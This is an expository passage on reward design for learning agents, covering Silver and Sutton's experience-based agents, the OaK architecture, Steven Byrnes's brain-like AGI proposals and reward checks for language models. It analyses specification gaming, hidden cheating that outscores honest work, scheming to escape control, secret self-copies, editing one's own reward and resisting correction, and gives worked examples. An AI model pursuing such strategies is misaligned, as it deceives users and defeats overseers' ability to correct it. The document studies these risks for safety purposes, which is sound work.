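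Vamplew and colleagues would give the agent a list of rewards instead of a single one. Such an agent can learn about every objective at once and adapt quickly when its user's priorities change. They also argue that an AGI with a single reward would carry an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour. Miura, in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), showed that a reward with several dimensions can capture any set of deterministic policies. According to Bowling and colleagues, this extra expressiveness always comes from violating at least one of their five axioms, so a designer who accepts all five does not need it.

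These results are a bigger problem for a designer who wants to steer the agent than for the claim that one reward can produce intelligence, which none of them disproves. The pebble collector would need to understand tides even if its reward failed to express what anyone wanted.

### A reward that the user can adjust

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an agent's proposal before anyone has tried it. If an expert rates cake recipes by reading them, the agent can't discover a good recipe that the expert would underrate. It could discover one if somebody baked the cakes and reported how they tasted. That report would be a grounded reward, because it measures a consequence of the agent's action.

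Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn from streams of experience that last for months or years, so an agent could make a recommendation now and see its effect on a user's health much later. The agent would also learn a world model and use it to predict, for example, how a visit to the gym would affect the user's sleep.

They sketch one way of giving such an agent a reward. A neural network reads the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a single number. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might return exam results. The user's reports of satisfaction then adjust the network. In symbols, with w for the network's settings:

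- the agent looks for the policy π_w that maximises the expected sum of the rewards r_w
- the network looks for the settings w that make the user most satisfied with π_w

This has the same form as the search for the bird's best reward, with the user's satisfaction in place of the number of worms eaten.

To see how it might work, suppose the network at first gives 1 point per 1,000 steps, 1 point per hour of sleep and 0.5 points for each beat by which the user's resting heart rate is below 70. The agent compares two plans:

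| | Walks and earlier nights | Hard training |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per day | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Hours of sleep | 8 | 5 |
| Resting heart rate | 66 | 64 |
| Reward at first | 10 + 8 + 2 = 20 | 20 + 5 + 3 = 28 |
| Reward after feedback | 2 + 16 + 2 = 20 | 4 + 10 + 3 = 17 |

The agent starts by recommending hard training. After a week the user reports being exhausted, and the network lowers the weight on steps to 0.2 and raises the weight on sleep to 2. The agent now recommends the walks. This one piece of feedback affects every later recommendation. Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to guide a large amount of autonomous learning in this way.

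The proposal is only a few paragraphs long. It doesn't specify how to train the network or how the network should work out which of the agent's many actions made the user unhappy.

### How OaK divides a long task

Some grounded rewards arrive very rarely. If an agent's reward is a student's Spanish exam result, it may come only once a year, which gives the agent little guidance on what to do today. Sutton's OaK architecture deals with this by having the agent set its own smaller tasks. OaK stands for "Options and Knowledge", where an option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop.

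MIT CSAIL's announcement of a lecture by Sutton lists five steps, which the agent repeats continually:

1. Create a new feature, a number that describes some aspect of the situation, such as how close the agent is to a charger.
2. Set a subtask of reaching a state where that feature is high.
3. Learn an option that solves the subtask.
4. Learn a model of what the option leads to.
5. Plan with the model, treating the whole option as if it were a single action.

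An agent that can plan with "go to the charger" doesn't have to consider every step along the corridor. But invented subtasks could also distract it, just as the bonus for entering Room 3 made an agent walk in and out.

Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by keeping the ordinary reward in every subtask and adding a bonus only when the option stops. If the option stops after K steps in state s, its score is

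R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹R_K + γᴷ⁻¹z(s)

z(s) = V̂(s) + (w̄ − w) · x(s)

R₁ to R_K are the ordinary rewards, and V̂(s) is the agent's estimate of the value of the state where it stops. The last term is the bonus, where x(s) is the strength of the feature, w is its current weight in the value estimate, and w̄ is one of the highest weights it has had. If the feature is a charger, w might be low while the battery is full. The bonus makes the agent learn the way to the charger in advance, for times when reaching it will matter more.

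Suppose stopping in Room 3 gives a bonus of 0.5, all other rewards and values are zero, and the discount factor is 0.99 per step. An agent that stops as soon as it enters scores 0.5. If it steps out and back in before stopping, it scores 0.99² × 0.5 ≈ 0.49, because passing through the room earns nothing and the two extra steps delay the bonus.

The agent also gains nothing by repeating the option unless the ordinary reward makes that worthwhile. The bonus helps the agent learn the option, but the agent ignores it when deciding whether to use the option. When the agent plans, its model of the option predicts only the ordinary reward it will collect and the state it will end up in.

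Sutton and colleagues tested this in a simulated building with two rooms joined by a doorway. Reaching the goal in the second room gave a reward of 1, but the shortest path to the doorway crossed an area where each step gave a reward of -1. A reward-respecting option went around this area, and planning with it was much faster than planning with single steps. Planning was slower with an option that took the shortest path through the area than with no option.

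The size of the bonus matters too. With w̄ set to 1, the option went around the penalized area, but with w̄ set to 100 it took the shortest path, because the bonus outweighed the penalties. Setting w̄ to 10 gave a route in between and still made planning faster.

### What OaK monitors, and what it still lacks

According to NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of another talk by Sutton, every weight that an OaK agent learns has its own step size, which the agent also learns. An ordinary learner changes each weight by

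change in wᵢ = α · δ · xᵢ

where δ is the prediction error, xᵢ is the strength of the feature and α is a step size shared by all the weights. OaK replaces α with a separate αᵢ for each weight and tunes it by online cross-validation, in which each new experience tests what the agent learned from earlier ones. Suppose the number on a screen sometimes coincides with a reward by chance. Large changes to that feature's weight make later predictions worse, so its step size shrinks and the agent stops reacting to the coincidence.

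The agent also gets feedback on its features. Sutton and colleagues count an option as useful if, in at least one state, planning with its model gives a higher expected value than any other choice. They also see no point in setting a subtask for a feature whose contribution to value never changes. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* describes OaK as a self-reinforcing loop, and the agent would learn from this kind of feedback which features are worth building on.

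Silver and Sutton's agents monitor both what they learn and how fast, which is more self-monitoring than most of the earlier designs have. But all of this monitoring measures success by the reward, so it can't detect a mistake in the reward.

OaK as a whole is still a plan. The 2022 experiments covered the steps from subtask to planning, in small grids where the researchers supplied the features. Nobody yet has a reliable way for an agent to keep inventing useful features in a world as complicated as ours. Deep networks also tend to forget old knowledge when they learn something new, and gradually lose the ability to learn. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) calls the design "one answer" to the need for agents that learn continually, plan and build up high-level knowledge.

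Sutton is now pursuing these ideas at Oak Lab, while Silver has founded a company called Ineffable Intelligence. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation. He and Javed want to build a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. The Tech (2026) reports on a lecture Sutton gave at MIT in May. He considers large-scale pretraining a dead end for superintelligence and wants agents to keep learning after their release. These aims concern how an agent should learn and don't specify which reward it should learn from.

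### Gaming the fitness score

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably learn mainly by reinforcement, but he doesn't think their reward scheme would make it safe.

Byrnes's first objection is specification gaming. The fitness agent could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. If the tracker recorded 100,000 steps a day while the user slept 7 hours and had a resting heart rate of 70, the agent would earn 107 points under the original weights and 34 after the feedback. The walking plan earns 20 in both cases. Byrnes also imagines an agent that forces the user to exercise or drugs them to sleep longer, and a Spanish tutor that bribes the examiner. If the reward also included the user's satisfaction, the agent could pressure the user into reporting that all is well.

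A user who found the tracker on the shaker would complain, and the network would change the reward. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop": train the agent, see what it does, and change something if it does the wrong thing. He expects the loop to work well for some time, but to fail once the agent plans well enough to treat the correction as an obstacle.

The fitness example shows the incentive. Suppose the agent adds up its points over a year using the weights it has now:

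- If it recommends walks all year, it gets 365 × 20 = 7,300 points.
- If it uses the shaker openly and the user stops it after 10 days, it gets 340 + 355 × 20 = 7,440.
- If it uses the shaker and hides this all year, it gets 365 × 34 = 12,410.

Quick correction limits the gain from open cheating to 140 points, but cheating that the agent hides from the user still gains 5,110. An agent that can't deceive the user never gets the larger reward, which is why the loop can work for years before it fails.

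Byrnes also considers the two-level scheme, in which feedback adjusts the network. His example is a network that chooses weights for 100 measured signals. He argues that if a capable agent would behave dangerously under every possible choice of weights, a cleverer way of choosing them doesn't help.

The main dispute is whether every setting is dangerous. Byrnes's examples make this plausible for weighted sums of simple measurements, since an agent can usually change a measurement without changing what it stands for. A network that understood language might do better, because it could recognise that shaking a tracker isn't exercise. Byrnes replies that a learned reward changes the form of specification gaming without removing it. In *Foom & Doom 2* he attributes this to designers writing reward functions in code, not in natural language. A network with good judgement would still make cheating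 harder, although a planner could search for its mistakes, as in Byrnes's hypothetical about a frozen network in LeCun's robot.

The designer could also limit the agent to short-term goals, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour. The agent would then have little reason to prepare a long deception, but it would also lose the ability to work towards distant goals, one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's proposal.

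### Goal misgeneralisation

As the example of the two food boxes showed, learned values can go wrong even when the reward is right. Byrnes's second objection is that such errors become dangerous in an agent that invents new plans, because the agent judges each plan by its learned values before any true reward arrives.

Suppose a green light comes on in the workshop whenever the agent solves a puzzle. One value function could assign high value to solved puzzles, and another could assign it to the green light. Both fit everything the agent has experienced, so training gives no reason to prefer either. If the agent later finds the light switch, the second value function will favour turning on the light instead of solving puzzles.

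In this case the agent corrects its mistake when it turns on the light, gets no reward and lowers its estimate. A participant in the Alignment Forum discussion of Byrnes's post pointed out that an agent that keeps learning doesn't spend most of its time in unfamiliar situations, because each situation becomes familiar once the agent has been in it. This is an advantage of Silver and Sutton's design over a system that stops learning when its developers release it.

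The same participant noted two exceptions. One is an action the agent can't undo. If the agent plans to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its reward function, a correction may come too late. The other is a situation the agent deliberately avoids, because it never collects the experience that would change its behavior.

Like Turner, Byrnes illustrates avoidance with people who refuse addictive drugs. Some recovering addicts go further and take medicine that blocks the drug's pleasant effects, which amounts to editing their own reward function. This is sensible for a person, but if an AI system did the same, its designer could no longer control it by changing the reward.

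### Would such an agent care about people?

An agent that games its reward might do little harm if it also cared about the people around it. Byrnes thinks Silver and Sutton's agents would not care about them, and that two familiar experiences mislead us about this.

Someone who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream. Most people also feel some pull to fit in with what others do, especially those they admire. Byrnes attributes this to social drives in the human reward function. An agent without such drives would learn how queues work and what Ahmed wants, but would join the queue only if this helped it get something it already valued.

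Pretraining teaches a language model to produce text like the text it observes, so a model trained on human writing picks up human habits, including kindness. An agent that learns almost everything from reward has no such mechanism. Watching kind people would help it predict what they do, and it would act kindly itself when this increased its reward.

Byrnes concludes that such an agent would almost certainly be faking any kindness it showed, unless somebody invents a reward function that makes kindness rewarding in itself. This is a strong prediction about systems nobody has built, and it is weaker for an agent that starts from a pretrained language model, which could keep some of the model's habits. Silver and Sutton don't rule out such a start. Byrnes is working on what such a reward function might look like, and suspects it would have to respond to the agent's thoughts as well as its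 actions.

### The case that learning from experience helps safety

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting on their own for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents that no longer reason like humans may be harder to understand. But they also expect three safety benefits.

An agent that keeps learning can adapt when hardware fails or a pandemic changes society. It could also notice that its behaviour upsets people and change that behaviour.

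Second, people can correct an agent's reward gradually. If an agent were told to make paperclips and began to use up too many resources, signs of human concern could change its reward before the damage became serious. Silver and Sutton compare this to how people revise the goals they set for one another when they see someone gaming the system. They add that gradual correction doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

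Third, learning from the physical world takes time. Even if an AI system designs a new drug, the trials can't finish overnight. Such delays may slow any process in which AI improves itself.

The second benefit depends on people noticing a problem in time to act. Byrnes's objection applies most directly here, because the agent has a reason to control the signs of concern that are supposed to correct it.

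The slow pace of the world is a more independent safeguard, but it also delays corrections to the reward. A user who judges a Spanish tutor by a yearly exam can correct its reward only once a year, while the tutor may need only minutes to break into the examiner's computer. Delay therefore protects people best when the agent needs the physical world more than people need quick feedback.

### Trying the design in the four rooms

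Suppose the user asks for solved puzzles, and the reward network returns 1 whenever a counter in the workshop records one. The screen and the panel don't affect this reward, so their features never gain weight in the agent's value estimate. An OaK agent therefore sets no subtasks for them and doesn't get stuck in either room. But until it solves its first puzzle, the workshop's features have no weight either, so it has to find that first reward by chance or with some added method of exploration.

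After that, the agent can treat common parts of a puzzle as subtasks, learn options for them, and combine those options to solve harder puzzles. It might also solve the same easy puzzle repeatedly, since each solution gives a reward of 1. If the user complains, the network can stop rewarding repeats. This is an advantage over AIXI, whose equation doesn't include a user who could notice that learning has stopped.

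The agent still gains by visiting the terminal, even if a user sends it back after one step. Such a visit takes six steps of walking, but with γ = 0.99 it is worth 0.97 + 0.99⁷ × 9.6 = 9.9, compared with 9.6 for staying at work. The rule about stopping bonuses doesn't help, because the terminal changes the ordinary reward. OaK's planning could make the problem worse by turning the walk to Room 4 into an option that the agent can use from anywhere in the building.

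Whether feedback can fix this depends on what the terminal controls. If the terminal overwrites the number that the network sends to the agent, changing the network has no effect while the agent is in Room 4. If it only adds false entries to the puzzle counter, the user can make the network rely on something else, such as direct observation of the workbench.

Suppose the user looks at the workbench every 100 steps, and the network cancels the counter's rewards if there is no newly solved puzzle. An agent that knows the schedule can spend ten steps solving one puzzle, six walking and the other 84 at the terminal. The user then finds a newly solved puzzle at every visit, so the agent keeps about 85 units of reward per 100 steps, compared with the 10 it could earn by only solving puzzles.

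## Byrnes's brain-like AGI: rewards that respond to thoughts

Silver and Sutton's agents get their reward from measured consequences, so they can gain by deceiving the people doing the measuring. Steven Byrnes thinks that every reward based only on visible behaviour has this weakness. He looks for an alternative in the human brain, which he believes rewards and punishes thoughts as well as actions. He studies brain-like AGI, a hypothetical system that would learn and plan in ways similar to the brain. It would have a world model, a value function and a reward function, and programmers would have to write the reward function.

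### A learning part and a steering part

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning part, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts with random settings and learns within a single lifetime. The steering part, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify. These circuits produce innate drives, such as disliking pain and enjoying food when hungry, and so act as the brain's reward function.

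The genes can't know in advance which concepts a person will learn, so the steering part can't simply look them up. Trained predictors connect the two parts. *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of Byrnes's online introduction to the subject that he last revised in January 2026, explains how:

1. The learning part produces a thought, such as a plan to open a cupboard.
2. The predictors guess which signals the steering part will send as a result. One of them guesses the reward, and this predictor is the value function.
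3. The steering part uses the guesses, together with any direct evidence from the senses, to send out its actual signals. A good thought stays in mind and may lead to action, while a bad one gives way to another.
4. The predictors compare their guesses with the actual signals and adjust.

The world model learns separately. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gives someone a new belief but no new desire, whereas enjoying a new activity makes them want to do it again.

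### The spider that crawls out of sight

Byrnes follows one signal through this system in *Social drives 1* (2025). Suppose someone sees a large spider. An innate circuit can detect it from visual input, and the steering part triggers fright and a negative reward. The spider then crawls under the bed, where it is still nearby but no innate circuit can detect it because it is out of sight.

In an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, the negative reward would stop here. The value function might still assign a negative value to the hidden spider for a while, because the situation is similar to seeing it, but experience would soon correct this. If the estimate started at −8 and moved halfway to the actual reward of 0 at each step, it would be about −0.008 after ten steps, and the agent would have learned that closing its eyes solves the problem.

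Byrnes proposes that the brain avoids this by putting another predictor ahead of the reward. This predictor learns which thoughts go with fright. When the senses provide direct evidence, the evidence determines the reaction. When they don't, the steering part accepts the prediction:

reaction = direct evidence if there is any, otherwise the prediction

error = reaction − prediction

While the spider is out of sight, the reaction equals the prediction, so the error is 0 and the predictor doesn't change. But the reaction still produces a real negative reward. If that reward is −8, the value function settles at −8 instead of 0, and the person keeps avoiding the bed.

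The same mechanism can make a mistaken fear persist. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes points out that someone may stay afraid of harmless garden spiders after thousands of encounters. The thought of a spider triggers the fright, and nothing in the brain marks the fright as an error. Unlearning the fear may take carefully planned exposure therapy.

### Two classes of reward

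*Reward Function Design* (2025) calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. Other rewards also depend on what the agent is thinking:

behaviour-only: r = f(actions, world)

thought-dependent: r = f(actions, world, thoughts)

Suppose an agent solves a puzzle while planning to steal tomorrow's answers. If its reward depends only on behaviour, it gets the same reward as an honest agent, but a reward that depends on its thoughts could be negative as soon as it thinks of the plan.

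Almost all rewards in the reinforcement learning literature are behaviour-only, including points for winning at chess. The score that a neural network gives to a language model's answer is also behaviour-only, because it depends only on the text. Schmidhuber's curiosity reward is thought-dependent, since it measures changes in the agent's own predictor, but Byrnes thinks that curiosity makes an agent harder to control. He therefore regards thought-dependent rewards as necessary but not sufficient for a safe brain-like AGI.

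### Does punishment teach honesty or concealment?

Byrnes argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that behaviour-only rewards teach an agent not to get caught. By scheming, he means pretending to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape control. The argument has five steps:

1. People and automatic checks will miss some misbehaviour, however hard they try.
2. An agent has to break rules sometimes in order to learn them, and some of these breaches will go unnoticed and pay off.
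3. The reward therefore supports "follow the rules" most of the time, but supports "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" every time.
4. With enough training, the value function comes to match the more reliable pattern.
5. A capable planner extends this pattern to opportunities it has never had. A secret copy of itself on the internet could gather money and computing power, which would help with almost any goal, so the agent would make one if it were sure of getting away with it.

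To see how the fourth step could work, suppose breaking a rule earns 1 point if nobody notices and loses 10 if somebody does, and people notice 95% of breaches. The average breach is then worth −9.45 points. A value function that treats all breaches alike will learn to predict this average, which is 10.45 points too low whenever a breach goes unnoticed. A value function that also depends on who is watching can predict both outcomes, so training favours it.

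Developers could try to prevent this by setting up honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave, and punishing the agent whenever it takes one. Byrnes replies that a prisoner punished for several failed escapes still wants to leave, and would probably go if a riot later left the gates open and the guards dead. Similarly, the agent would learn to recognise traps. Byrnes still recommends honeypots, but for testing an agent's motives.

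Byrnes also questions the hope that an agent will learn "follow the rules" first because it is simpler. Game-playing programs already learn exceptions, such as that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue. He also doubts that honesty is the simpler idea. Both "don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people" require a model of what others believe, and getting caught has the more obvious result, since people become annoyed.

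A reader called Rohin raised two harder objections. First, training rewards an action only for what happens within some limited time. If that time is short, a slow plan to gain power would succeed too late to be rewarded, so training would not favour it. Byrnes answers that people's plans can extend far beyond their experience, and gives the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan. The example shows that a learner can form such plans, but not that a lab's training would produce the one Byrnes fears. Rohin thought Byrnes should conclude only that scheming might happen.

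Second, overseers only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them, and AI assistants could help. Byrnes accepted part of this argument and rewrote a passage. He now grants that such assistants might keep an equally powerful agent from drifting very far, but he still expects the agent to want to escape. He compares it to a child who loves climbing and says they want to go to space. Parents can easily keep the child out of a rocket, but they would find it much harder to prevent the wish.

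Another reader objected that the same argument applies to Byrnes's own proposal. If thought-dependent rewards are also imperfect, an agent could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed. Access to thoughts closes one gap in the reward, but the argument's third and fourth steps apply to any gap that remains.

### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes believes that people escape this argument, at least some of the time, because of their social drives. He proposes that a single brain circuit produces four kinds of reward:

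| | The other person isn't thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| You see them as a friend | Sympathy: you enjoy their happiness and suffer from their pain | Approval: you enjoy being liked and dislike being blamed |
| You see them as an enemy | Schadenfreude: you enjoy their pain | Provocation: you enjoy picking a fight |

He would leave the bottom row out of an AGI.

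Sympathy alone would not be enough. A person who feels bad about a friend's suffering can help, but can also look away, decide that the friend is unimportant or start to see the friend as an enemy. The last three are ways of gaming the reward by controlling one's own thoughts. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why people ever keep paying attention to someone in pain than why they look away. Sympathy can also attach to the wrong things, such as teddy bears. A powerful planner with only this reward might force pleasure on everyone, like the robot with the heroin in his criticism of LeCun.

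In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes looks to approval as a counterweight. Most people would be ashamed to drug a friend against their will, even if the friend would enjoy it. Approval affects people even when they are alone, because the brain can reward a thought. A person whose friends like baggy jeans gets a small reward from imagining the friends' reaction. Byrnes guesses that someone may do this 10,000 times a day, and he explains pride as the result.

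This habit is a form of self-monitoring. Minsky's B-brain and the metacognitive loop also watch for trouble, but they get no reward for watching. Byrnes's agent gets a reward from the check itself whenever the imagined observer is pleased, so it has a reason to keep checking and to behave well when nobody is there. However, its standard comes from the people it admires, so if it admires cruel people, it can monitor itself constantly and still take pride in cruelty.

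The reward can also become entirely independent of behaviour. In an imagined debate with himself, Byrnes mentions people who write themselves into stories in which a fictional hero compliments them. He considers this uncommon, but a machine that could imagine praise more vividly than people do might spend much of its time imagining it.

Byrnes worries more about power. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. An agent far more capable than everyone else might find that picture absurd and lose its reason to be honest. But he also avoids lies that nobody would mind, and he readily disagrees with people in public when he knows it will annoy them. People can also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and no amount of power would help anyone manipulate a character who doesn't exist. He concludes that some kinds of pride could survive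 an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the designer sets them up correctly.

Byrnes illustrates the set-up with a man called Bob who becomes proud of his knowledge of wine. Bob may start because people he admires love wine, or he may love wine first and come to admire others who do. Byrnes distrusts the first route for an AGI, since an agent that wants a particular person's approval may learn to look honest instead of being honest. He prefers to give the agent an innate dislike of confusion. It might then come to admire clear thinkers and take pride in finding the truth and sharing it. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". He expects this plan to fail, but it is his favourite because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

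### When to stop correcting desires

Each correction brings the value function closer to the reward. This removes mistakes, but if the reward is flawed, the agent eventually learns to exploit the flaws. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its data too closely. It leads to specification gaming, because the updates make the agent's desires worse. Stopping the corrections early to avoid this creates the opposite problem, under-sculpting, in which missing updates lead to goal misgeneralisation.

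Stopping early has two problems. The agent's final desires depend on what it happened to experience first, and the concepts behind those desires keep changing as it learns. An agent that wants "human flourishing" may have to apply the phrase to a technology that nobody has imagined, without human instincts to guide it. There may also be no good moment to stop, because an agent could learn "don't get caught" before "don't mislead people" and so have the wrong desires from the start.

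Byrnes suggests that the brain stops some corrections and continues others. To show how, he imagines an all-powerful being that offers him a button. On the first day, pressing it would put a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and save 100,000 people from HIV, so he would press it. The offers get worse, and by the tenth day the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for his spouse. He would refuse that offer even though nobody would ever find out if he accepted.

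An agent with a behaviour-only reward would learn from each undetected press that pressing pays. Byrnes thinks he would not, for two reasons. The thought of the aliens' suffering triggers sympathy, which is a real negative reward. And the predictor behind that sympathy learns only when a person is present:

change in predictor = α · error if the senses detect a person, otherwise 0

Innate circuits that respond to faces, voices and touch detect whether a person is present. When no one is present, the predictor keeps making predictions but stops learning, as in the hidden spider example. This would explain why most people don't gradually learn to cheat their friends when those friends are absent.

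One reader guessed that at least 1 to 5% of people would keep pressing the button, and thought that depending on others and fearing punishment explain more of human decency than sympathy does. Another pointed out that for most of history people lived alongside slaves and felt little about their suffering. This is harder to fit into the theory, because the slaves were physically present and the predictor should have been learning. Byrnes can appeal to the mental habits that switch sympathy off, and he says it is enough that some people are kind, since that proves kindness is possible. But an AGI designer needs to know why some people are kind and others are not.

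By 2026 Byrnes was describing a dilemma over whether an agent should keep learning from labels of good and bad. If it does, new technology will eventually put it in situations where the labels no longer match what people meant. If it stops, its concepts will change until what it learned from the labels means something else, much as LeCun's fixed cost can lose its meaning when its input features change.

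### Refusing the drug

Many people who have never tried an addictive drug refuse it because they don't want to become addicts. Their reward function would rate the drug highly, but they choose plans using their value function, which rates taking the drug as bad. Since they never take it, they never get the reward that would change their minds. Byrnes, who has always avoided cigarettes for this reason, calls this kind of avoidance "deliberate incomplete exploration".

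An agent of this kind might resist the terminal in Room 4 for the same reason that Turner's cleaning robot leaves its reward button alone. If it has trained in the workshop and come to value solved puzzles, it assigns a value of 9.6 to the workshop and 0 to a future at the terminal.

The agent's resistance depends on what it experiences first. Suppose it enters Room 4 by accident, and after each step its estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of staying. With γ = 0.99, the estimate after n steps is 100 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ), which passes 9.6 after about 100 steps. A short visit therefore does little harm, but the agent becomes addicted if it stays long enough. An agent that found the terminal before solving any puzzles would have no reason to leave.

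An innate dislike of confusion would also steer the agent away from the screen, which it can never understand, and from the panel once it knew all 16 settings. If it admired people who solve puzzles, pride could keep it working on kinds of puzzle it had already mastered. But if it could get a reward of 0.2 per step by imagining their applause, it would earn twice as much by daydreaming in the corridor as it could by solving puzzles.

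The designer may not welcome this self-control, because it also gives the agent a reason to resist corrections to its reward, as the repaired planner of Everitt and colleagues might. The agent might even edit its own code, which would be much easier than brain surgery is for humans. Byrnes expects advanced agents to protect their goals by default, but not inevitably, since people often welcome changes in their own desires as they age.

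### Evidence from neuroscience

The broad division between learning and steering has some support. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) cites small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, parenting and other social behaviour. Byrnes expects the same in humans. The rodent findings are evidence that innate circuits influence social behaviour, but they don't show that these circuits reward thoughts in the way he proposes.

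The claim that the cortex learns from scratch is more controversial. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly supports it. Byrnes expects most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, to disagree strongly, because they think evolution built specialised abilities into the cortex. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether to describe the brain's learning as reinforcement learning.

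The circuit behind sympathy and approval is Byrnes's own hypothesis. Beren Millidge offered a simpler explanation in 2023, arguing that empathy follows naturally from the way brains learn to predict reward, so evolution didn't need to add a special ability. In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes replies that brains easily learn different feelings about similar things, such as tofu and feta. Any feeling that another person's pain causes just by resembling your own should therefore fade unless something keeps renewing it.

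In an experiment described by the University of Southern California's Dornsife College, people came to care more about someone after receiving rewards linked to that person's happiness, and they still cared after the rewards stopped. Ordinary learning can apparently produce some concern for others, which fits Millidge's view. Their concern may have lasted because the brain stops correcting such feelings, as Byrnes proposes, or simply because it forgets slowly.

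Byrnes has only sketched how to engineer this. The AGI would need concepts for human emotions, which he suggests it could learn by first watching a lot of YouTube. Its programmers would have to find and label those concepts so that the reward function could use them. The AGI would then have to apply the concepts to real people, and its reward would have to respond. Byrnes says nobody has a complete working model of human emotions to build on. One reader proposed starting with toy environments in which a penalty on certain thoughts competes with a temptation to cheat. These tests could show whether agents learn to avoid the bad behaviour or just the thoughts that trigger the penalty.

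### The case against reinforcement learning and search

In 2026 Byrnes extended his argument to any AGI that chooses its actions mainly by reinforcement learning or by searching through plans. He expects such a system to be ruthless by default, meaning it would have no concern of its own for whether people live or die.

A reward function is computer code, and a good learning algorithm finds whatever scores well on that code, whether or not the programmer intended it. *The technical alignment problem* mentions a Tetris program that avoided losing by pausing the game forever, and an image classifier that inferred the labels from where the files were stored on the disk. Programmers can fix such problems, but Byrnes expects this to stop working with capable planners, as in the fitness example. He knows of no reward function that would be safe for them to maximise.

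Byrnes argues that a more intelligent agent would understand what its designers intended, but that this understanding would not make it adopt their intention. He borrows a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens prove that they created humanity and that they meant people to eat their own children. People would understand the aliens' intention and still refuse to adopt it.

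Evolution produced some kindness, but Byrnes doubts that competition between AI systems would do the same. Evolution selected among an enormous number of reward functions, each tested over many whole lifetimes. Developers can't afford millions of large training runs, so he expects them to write most of the reward function by hand.

Byrnes does not claim that disaster is certain. He compares this kind of AGI to space travel, which also sounds terrifying when described plainly, but which people manage by studying everything that could go wrong. Still, he thinks nobody should build AGI this way without a much better plan for making it friendly. His argument mostly leaves out today's language models, because he thinks their behaviour comes mainly from imitating people.

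The strength of the argument depends partly on the dispute with Millidge. Tetris programs and image classifiers have no concept of a person, so their behavior shows that algorithms exploit flawed rewards but reveals little about whether concern for others could arise in a more sophisticated agent. If such concern arises easily, ruthlessness is a less likely default. If it needs a special circuit, as Byrnes believes, designers have to find that circuit or invent a substitute.

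Some of Byrnes's readers doubt that even an excellent reward function would be enough. One compared the reward function to a child's genes, which provide inclinations but not a finished character, and suggested building on it with years of teaching. Byrnes agrees that goals depend on experience as well as reward, but answers that no upbringing could make up for a bad reward function. He adds that an AGI that keeps learning will eventually learn from the real world, where no programmer controls its experiences.

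Another reader thinks that an agent with long-term goals will eventually find a way around any immediate feeling. Someone whose quickest way to work goes through a foul-smelling passage can put on a mask, because disliking a smell doesn't make anyone averse to blocking it. A very capable agent might suppress guilt in the same way. Byrnes's best answer, which he says might work, is that pride concerns a whole life and not just the present moment, so a proud agent would also be ashamed of a plan to silence its conscience. Each drive would still need the right strength. Too much sympathy would overwhelm the agent's respect for people's wishes, too little would have no effect, and Byrnes doesn't know which strengths in between are safe.

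## Language-model agents: checkable answers and self-made rewards

Language models first learn to imitate human text, which is why Byrnes mostly leaves them out of his argument. But developers then train them further by reinforcement, and in mathematics and programming a program can often supply the reward. Unit tests, short programs that check whether code behaves correctly, can grade software, and a proof checker can grade a formal proof.

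This reward doesn't require a person to judge each answer. But somebody has to write the tests, and a model can sometimes pass them without solving the problem.

### One update, step by step

The model receives a problem x and makes several attempts at it. Each attempt y earns a reward r of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, give the standard rule for changing the model's parameters θ:

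Δθ = α · average over attempts of (r − r̄) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here r̄ is the model's average reward on this problem. The rule is the policy gradient that Turner discusses, with r̄ subtracted from each attempt's reward, so an attempt becomes more likely only if its reward is above average.

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. Then r̄ is 0.25, each passing attempt gets a weight of 0.75, and each failing one gets −0.25. To see what this does to the probabilities, imagine a model that can give only two answers, one right and one wrong. It keeps a score for each answer, and an answer's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. If the right answer has a probability of 0.25, the gradient for its score is 0.75 after a right attempt and −0.25 after a wrong one. The average update is

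[2 × 0.75 × 0.75 + 6 × (−0.25) × (−0.25)] / 8 = 0.19

With α = 1, the right answer's score rises by 0.19 and the wrong answer's falls by the same amount. The probability of a right answer goes from 25% to about 33%.

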